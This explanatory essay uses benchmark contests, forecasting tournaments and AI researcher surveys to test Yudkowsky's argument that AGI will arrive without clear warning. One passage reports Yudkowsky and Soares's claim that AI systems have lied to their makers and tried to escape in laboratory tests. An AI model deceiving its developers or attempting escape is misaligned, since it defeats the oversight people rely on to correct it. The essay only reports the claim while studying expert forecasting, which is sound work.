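# Did large language models arrive without expert warning? Evidence from forecasts since 2020

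## The claim that advanced AI would give no clear warning

AI forecasters put dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do. Some predict the best score any system will reach by a certain day on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Others answer surveys or enter dates on public forecasting sites such as Metaculus. Much of the interest is in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because researchers and governments want to know how long they have to prepare for it.

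Since 2020 the discussion has centered on large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from training rather than hand-written rules. They learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and they produce whole passages by repeating the prediction. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, opened the chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-3 already surprised people in the field. In an interview with the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the interviewer remarked on how well the model did on some language benchmarks without extra training for them.

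Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before the arrival of AGI would make it clear to everybody that AGI was near. He was arguing against people who wanted to put off AI safety work until AGI looked close. The years from GPT-3 to GPT-4 allow a partial test of his view because forecasters and researchers had recorded numerical predictions.

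### The 2017 essay

The essay opens with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, a result that Lumen Learning's psychology textbook also gives. In another version, each student sat with actors told to ignore the smoke. One of the ten students reported it, as the psychologists wrote in a passage that Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* reprints.

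Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look frightened. Each student stays outwardly calm while checking the others, and takes their calm as a sign that all is well. He argued that a fire alarm gets people to leave even though it is not good evidence of fire. He could not remember one ever going off for a real fire, and he thought smoke under a door was a stronger sign. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, and this common knowledge makes it socially safe to leave. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would create such common knowledge.

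He then cited Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first airplane. According to the collection Aviation Quotations, Wright himself recounted the remark in a speech in Paris in November 1908. He was recalling a private conversation from seven years earlier, so this is weak evidence.

The other example is Enrico Fermi, who directed the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Yudkowsky wrote that three years earlier Fermi had been 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. The physicist Leo Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, seem to describe the same episode. Early in 1939, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent.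 Nobody had yet detected those neutrons; Szilard and Walter Zinn did so that March. Fermi was therefore giving odds on an open question in physics, and the chain reaction's later success does not show that his estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

Szilard had the same facts and wanted to take precautions at once. An approach to the US Navy came to nothing. In August he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who received it in October. So a well-informed physicist gave warning more than three years ahead, but had great trouble getting anyone to act on it. The case supports Yudkowsky's view of how warnings spread better than it supports the idea that experts saw nothing.

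Yudkowsky also argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, while most experts judge from average knowledge. Three months before the first chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was far off, because he knew everything known inside the project. A physicist outside the project could still have said "fifty years" while the reactor was running. Yudkowsky says experts also tend to judge how far off an advance is by how hard the work feels with current tools, even though tools improve. Based on informal answers on Twitter, he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole neural-network field could do about five years earlier.

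He doubted that most people who confidently called AGI distant were relying on any model of progress. He thought the same of AI researchers' answers to a 2016 survey, since rewording one question had moved the answer by 77 years. He concluded that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments more than one or two years ahead, and that anyone who can will be hard to distinguish from those who cannot.

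Yudkowsky also did not expect a dramatic success to settle the matter, because the first impressive tasks that machines master are likely to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overrated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mostly that chess was easier than they had supposed, and only a little about AI. He took AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general, but he admitted that anyone could argue the opposite.

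### Three claims and what would test them

The essay contains three claims on which forecasts bear in different ways:

1. Experts outside the leading projects misjudge progress even at short range.
2. AGI seems decades away until shortly before it arrives.
3. No sign short of AGI itself produces agreement that it is near.

Claim 1 can be tested by comparing forecasts with results. A forecaster's median is the value she thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Her 90% interval is the range she gives a 90% chance of containing the result. She is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as she said they would, so about 90% of results fall inside her 90% intervals. Claim 1 gains support if results keep falling outside the intervals on the same side, as the 2022 score on the mathematics benchmark MATH did. It loses support if most results fall inside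 and the misses are on both sides. Results from the same year are not independent, because a single new model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. A strict test would also compare these forecasters with people inside the leading projects, who should do better if peak knowledge is what matters.

Claim 2 can't be fully tested without an agreed date for the arrival of AGI, but forecasts can still show whether the expected date is moving later, staying the same or moving earlier. Median forecasts that stayed thirty years away through the release of GPT-4 would fit the claim, while a fall from decades to a few years, well before AGI arrives, would count against it.

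For claim 3, the spread of expert opinion matters more than the median. If the median dropped by twenty years but the most and least worried experts remained as far apart as before, that would support Yudkowsky. A narrower spread would be only partial evidence against him, because experts may privately agree without knowing it. They might learn that they agree from a widely read survey.

### The panel and the Winograd schemas

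Yudkowsky's evidence on short-range forecasting was an anecdote from a conference, where most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative replies. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was Winograd schemas, on which a recent result was somewhere between 50 and 60%. The panelist who named these was confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years.

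A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. People resolve this without noticing, and the designers of the test assumed that a machine would need common sense to do the same. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

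Within months of the panel, Yudkowsky wrote, there was a big breakthrough, and he pointed to a paper with a score of up to 70%. He granted that this left the prediction standing. The score was also weaker than it looks. The paper that fits his description, by Liu and colleagues, covered only 70 schemas, which they had selected because the answers turn on cause and effect, as Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*. On the full standard set of 273 sentences the same team managed 52.8%. The best-known later results on that set were these:

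| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 language models combined | 63.7% |
| Early 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT with further training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on a large new set of similar sentences | 90.1% |

All four rely on language models. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun in each sentence with each of the two candidate nouns in turn, and chose the version to which their models assigned a higher probability. OpenAI applied the same method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

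Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but it was probably Beneficial AI 2017 at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a January 7 panel on human-level AI that included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whom Yudkowsky remembered as present. If that was the conference, the two years ended in January 2019 with the best score below 64%, and the panelist was right. A system passed 90% ten months later, so the same prediction for three years would have been wrong. The episode is therefore slight evidence against claim 1, but it fits well with Yudkowsky's remark that confidence about two years does not extend to ten.

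What happened after machines passed the test fits claim 3 better. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the test's designers by email that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for it without making progress on the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the test, later concluded that he had been correct. They may well have been right, since the winning systems had shown little beyond skill with pronouns. But their response fits the pattern Yudkowsky described, in which experts lower their opinion of an intelligence test after a machine passes it.

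### Why a surprise can follow a good forecast

Suppose an invention has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then 1 − 0.977^*t*, which reaches one half at about 30 years, the median wait. A year without the invention leaves the median wait unchanged, so it is still about 30 years just before the invention arrives. Yet the chance of arrival within the next five years is 1 − 0.977^5, or 11%.

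A forecaster who knew the exact odds would therefore say "about thirty years" every year, and would look foolish in the end, though she would still be calibrated. Over many inventions of this kind, about one in nine would arrive within five years of such a forecast. Her 90% interval would run from roughly 2 to 129 years, which summarizes what she knows better than the median does.

The lower the probability a forecaster gave to an early arrival, the more that arrival should count against her. If she gave an 11% chance of advanced AI within five years and a rival gave 50%, its arrival in that period favors the rival by 50 to 11, or between four and five to one. A few more cases could easily reverse that result. If she had given only 1%, the ratio would be fifty to one. A forecaster who gave either 11% or 1% could have summed up her view as "decades away", so readers can't tell from that phrase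 alone who was badly wrong.

Assuming a constant chance is generous, because it suits an invention that nobody can see approaching. Where progress is measurable, as it was with language models, a good forecaster should revise her dates as results come in, and a median stuck at 30 years would be a fault. Yudkowsky suspected that the best forecasters would say "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both a day before the event and decades before it. Claim 2 could therefore be true even of forecasters who make no mistakes. Claim 1 implies that experts were wrong, and the best way to check it is with forecasts that have short deadlines and cover many separate questions.

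His historical examples are also a biased sample. He chose flight and fission because the forecasts about them were so wrong, and he acknowledged that people had said "decades" when the technology really was decades away. A fair count would also include the forecasts that came true.

### Objections

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, rejected this picture of fire alarms. In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace (2021) pointed out that real alarms do not reliably free people from group paralysis. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, people sitting among actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for instructions, then responded readily when someone in a vest told them to go. She guessed that much of the benefit of alarms comes from alerting people who have not noticed a fire, and that people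 in schools and dormitories leave largely because an authority expects them to.

Grace argued more broadly that concern in a group rises or fades by steps, as when one person asks whether anyone else smells smoke and another goes to look. A small number of researchers were the first to worry about damage to the ozone layer; an official scientific report supported them in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few scientists and grew against opposition from others. She knew of no moment in either case that convinced everybody. People can act at whatever point in this process the evidence persuades them, and someone afraid of looking silly can point to GPT-3 instead of a private hunch. Grace accepted that embarrassment slows the process, and she was not sure that it would be fast enough for AI.

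Most of this is compatible with claim 3. If hardly any danger comes with an event that convinces everyone, AGI probably will not either, and Grace called herself agnostic on that point. Her cases count more against the inference from "no alarm" to "no action until it is too late". Her account also implies that expert forecasts should keep changing as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky instead expected the uncertainty to look much the same until very near the end, although he allowed that a flood of striking results might lead even skeptics to say that AGI was perhaps 15 years off.

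Yudkowsky has since restated the argument with Nate Soares. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that AIs had now done both in laboratory tests, and that the response had been "a collective shrug". They did not measure that response, and some other writers think a kind of alarm has already sounded.

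GPT-3 and GPT-4 were also not AGI as the essay meant it, so their arrival cannot show whether AGI itself comes without warning. It can show how well outsiders predicted a fast-moving part of the field, which is claim 1, but it tests claim 3 only indirectly, through the effect of a striking advance on expert opinion. The essay suggests a reason to examine that effect. Yudkowsky imagined skeptics insisting, almost to the last, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation with a human being, and he wrote as if an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. ChatGPT gave the public a fluent conversational program that most experts did not regard as AGI. If any sign short of AGI could bring experts to agree, this was a strong candidate, so it is reasonable to look for its effect in the dates they forecast for AGI before and after November 2022.

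## Forecasts of test scores: MATH, MMLU and after

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest suitable for testing claim 1. It ran on Hypermind, a site where people earn money by predicting events accurately. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, giving a full probability distribution for each date. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four dates.

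Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH has 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. The other two benchmarks tested vision. In one, systems had to recognize what was happening in short videos, and in the other, they had to classify small pictures that an attacker had subtly altered to fool them.

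### What the makers of MATH expected

One example problem in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colors. A program gets credit only for the final answer. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the dataset's problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

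The best language model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. Hendrycks and colleagues, who included Steinhardt, estimated how large a model would have to be to solve 40%. They measured size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the parameter count, as it roughly had so far, a model would need about 10^35 parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, so this model would be more than 10^23 times as large. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would probably need new algorithms.

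### June 2022

The Hypermind forecasters expected faster progress than that, but still far too little:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the two vision results were inside them. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.9^4 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3). But better language models caused both misses, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to two.

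Google's researchers achieved the MATH result with a model called Minerva, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). They started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that solved 8.8% of the problems, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Standard cleaning of web text often removes the symbols that give a formula its meaning, so the team took care to keep them, as Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explained in *Minerva*, Google's announcement. This training raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model write 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer raised it to 50.3%. Voting helps because wrong solutions tend to reach many different answers and so agree less often than correct ones.

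Size mattered less than these changes. A version of Minerva with under 9 billion parameters, about a twentieth of GPT-3's, scored 14.1% without voting, which was enough to beat the forecast. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering. Minerva was given four worked examples before each problem and wrote out its steps every time. Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed constant methods in their estimate of 10^35 parameters, and they were right that methods would have to change. It was surprising that existing techniques, combined with better data, were enough within 16 months.

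Google published Minerva on June 30, 2022, the date the contest's forecasts were for. Steinhardt was told that this was a coincidence. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% was above the best published score, 6.9%, but below what existing models could do. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already available to the public, solved 19.1% of the problems when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

DeepMind's Gopher had passed the MMLU forecast by December 2021, about four months after the contest began, with a score of 60.0%. Its successor, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022, so timing does not explain why the forecast was too low.

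### Were the forecasters just bad?

Steinhardt considered several possible explanations for the forecasters' errors. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date, which may have been too little to motivate much effort. Hypermind's interface capped the spread of the distributions people could enter, which could have made their intervals too narrow. The best forecasters might also not have taken part.

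Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had published his own predictions, which help show whether the interface was to blame for the misses. On MATH he had not used the widest spread available. He wrote afterward that he would have put more weight on high scores with a more flexible tool, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He called the prediction "quite poor". The interface is a better explanation for his miss on MMLU. He complained about the cap in his notes at the time, and he thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have put the result inside his 90% interval.

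Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members were better paid and could enter any distribution they liked, but they also underestimated progress on MATH. They predicted the score for 2026, and 50.3% was around their 75th percentile, so they gave roughly one chance in four that the score would be higher even by then. The best published score cannot fall, so their implied probability for 2022 was at most a quarter and presumably much lower.

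Forecasters in 2021 had some reason to use a wider distribution. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out, with hindsight, that few people had tried MATH yet. On another language benchmark, LAMBADA, scores had risen from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The first serious attempt at a new benchmark can produce a jump of this size, and a forecaster who knew that should have given such a jump more than a tiny chance.

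Steinhardt suspected that typical machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. When the forecasts came in, he was amazed that Hypermind's median for June 2025 was as high as 52%. Minerva came within two points of that level three years early. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and some of his students thought the difference was large. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is thin, since it consists of one man's reaction, his ranking of himself among his peers, and an anecdote. Hendrycks and colleagues did put a view in writing, but it was about what bigger models would achieve without new methods, and they gave no probability that new methods would arrive.

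### June 2023 and later

Steinhardt then set out his own forecasts in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), based on a one-hour exercise with his research group in July 2022. For MATH, the group listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as a better method than voting for choosing among its answers, and guessed that these improvements would add about 21 points if a large organization tried. The group also projected progress at 60% of its earlier speed, which gave 71%. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, moved a little toward the Metaculus median of 74%, and settled on 73%. For MMLU, he forecast 82%.

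The results were close to the forecasts. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) resolved at 69.6%, and its companion question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, at 86.4%. Both scores came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further for the mathematics test. The scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, respectively. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had.

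Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but underestimated MMLU scores for the second year running. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that this looked too low even without any new ideas. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, while Chinchilla scored 54.9% on them. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would have added (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points to Chinchilla's overall score, for a total of 74.2%. Hypermind kept its question open until mid-August, so the forecasters had a month to read his argument.

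One Hypermind forecaster later wrote that they had stayed out of an MMLU question in another tournament because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Yudkowsky's distinction between peak and average knowledge applied here, but the score was still predictable, since Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came close without inside information.

The forecasts for later dates were less accurate, at least for MATH. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. By December 2024, when the relevant results were public, the median for June 2024 was 91.1%. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% for January 1, 2025, so the June 2025 figure is very unlikely to have been lower. The July 2022 medians were therefore about 7 or 8 points too low for both dates. Hypermind's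 original medians from 2021, 31% and 52%, were too low by 60 and more than 40 points. On MMLU the leading models later passed 90%, roughly in line with the Metaculus medians of 88% and 93%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger comparison comes from a tournament in 2022 that brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI or other fields and some of them superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. They made predictions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

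| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. Taken alone, the Olympiad result favors the experts, who gave it a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the other group's 2.3%.

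In 2022 Steinhardt thought that experts underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. He had changed his mind by 2023, two years before this scoring, after seeing that the AI experts in the tournament put MATH at about 80% for 2024, almost exactly his own figure, while the superforecasters were lower. His earlier impression had come from hallway conversations, and he now thought that experts could do well when they had to write down numbers and had some small incentive to be right. He also allowed that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than other experts. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, apparently because many had not noticed Minerva, which appeared close to the deadline. This may explain some of the gap between them and the experts.

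Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress on climate technology, which suggests they were not cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and these climate technologies, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate. Across all the resolved short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

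Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This partly reflects the questions, many of which suited the rules because they were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule would have predicted Minerva's score on MATH, where extending the trend in 2021 gave the estimate of 10^35 parameters.

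An earlier set of forecasts shows a similar pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so Prieto found no overall bias. He doubted that some of the measures other than benchmarks had much to do with AI progress. For example, the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run numerical simulations.

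### Whether forecasters have caught up

Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. The 421 people who answered had mostly come through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, compared their median forecasts with the results:

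| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

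Apart from Cybench, the benchmark forecasts were fairly good, and one was too high. The overall median on FrontierMath was nearly perfect, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while forecasters were still answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterward, so the errors partly canceled.

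Respondents' largest error was to underestimate revenue, even though they expected unusually fast progress in AI. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, part of which dated from August 2024, but the true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was far too low. Participants could also enter 80% intervals, and only 58% of those for revenue contained the result, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

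A group selected for expertise has done worse on benchmarks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. But the section had only 15 problems at the time, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader noted that the top four earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The 2026 forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

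The panel's forecasts of time horizons are harder to excuse. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon here is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and the record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

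The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would grow from Mythos's level in May to about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the experts' median. METR's newer estimate is based on tasks that models complete half the time, so the 80% horizon may have grown more slowly. But the experts' median would be right only if the 80% horizon grew by no more than a tenth in almost eight months.

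## Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Steinhardt had judged machine-learning researchers' views from hallway conversations, but Grace's project, AI Impacts, has collected numerical forecasts from them since 2016. It surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, and 352 responded in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The questions have hardly changed, so the results show how opinion in the field changed as language models improved.

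Two of the questions concern human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

### How the answers become a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year. Half of them say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this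 average reaches 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Averaging the years instead would have let a few people decide the result. Among those who answered in years in 2023, the mean time to an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years and the median was 70, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

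Averaging probabilities can also make the headline date unstable when opinion is split. Suppose half the respondents are sure that an advance will come by 2040, and the other half are sure that it will come after 2100. The average then stays at 50% for sixty years, and a few changes of mind can move the headline date by decades. Opinion on FAOL is close to this split. For the years 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the average for FAOL passes 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but does not reach 80% until 2843. The large swings in the FAOL date may therefore reflect small changes of opinion.

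The choice of curve matters much less. A gamma distribution often can't pass through all three of a person's points, and more than 15% of the fits were very poor. When Adamczewski instead used curves that match every point, the average barely changed.

### The effect of wording

Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. The 2023 respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was wider in the two earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to estimate when four occupations, including surgeon, would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Those extra steps could plausibly lead them to give a later date.

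In a third approach, respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, those asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Even the longer figure was below the 37 years given by the whole 2022 sample, so this effect can't explain the drop between the two rounds. Every round used both versions of each question, so the change in the date is more trustworthy than the date itself.

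Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and used medians instead of means, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that medians were the better choice, but he argued strongly against publishing a single year. He also looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven of which gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers have mostly seen the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

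### Who answered

In 2023 AI Impacts recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two and offered each participant $50. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and got a response rate of 15%, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The rate had been 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues had similar views to the rest, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain the earlier dates forecast in 2023.

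*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace replied to several criticisms of this kind in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on its methods. She noted that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also thought the 15% response rate was respectable, since past research suggests about 10% for a mailing of that size.

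Some of her checks concern the danger of AI more than its timing. For example, people who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, but this comparison doesn't cover their dates. The clearest known bias in the dates makes them too late, because people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI sooner but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply.

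Grace conceded that the answers are inconsistent when the questions are worded differently. She added that the answers vary so much that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate, although this does not show how accurate the group's combined forecast is.

### When expectations moved

GPT-3 came out between the first two rounds, and the HLMI date moved by one year. The date then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. "Shrinking timelines" describes only this second change. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Of 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates and three had earlier ones. A 2019 survey can't show how forecasts changed between 2016 and 2022 because it used a different definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

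It is hard to say what changed researchers' minds. Specialists probably learned less from ChatGPT than the public did, since OpenAI's davinci-002 was already available during the 2022 survey. GPT-4 was a larger advance in ability, but 2023 also brought open letters about the dangers of AI, government hearings and constant press coverage. On Metaculus, where forecasters can revise their dates at any time, the predicted dates had already dropped sharply in the spring of 2022.

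Researchers in language processing were skeptical of scaling shortly before ChatGPT. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed them in May and June 2022. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important real-world problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. Someone could reject this strong claim and still expect fast progress. But because researchers greatly overestimated how common the belief was, it is less likely that most of them privately believed in scaling and kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

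The HLMI dates count somewhat against Yudkowsky's claim that AGI seems decades away until shortly before it arrives. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. It was still decades long, but it had fallen by more than the number of years that had passed. There was also an earlier warning that the median dates don't show. Even the 2022 respondents, taken together, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029.

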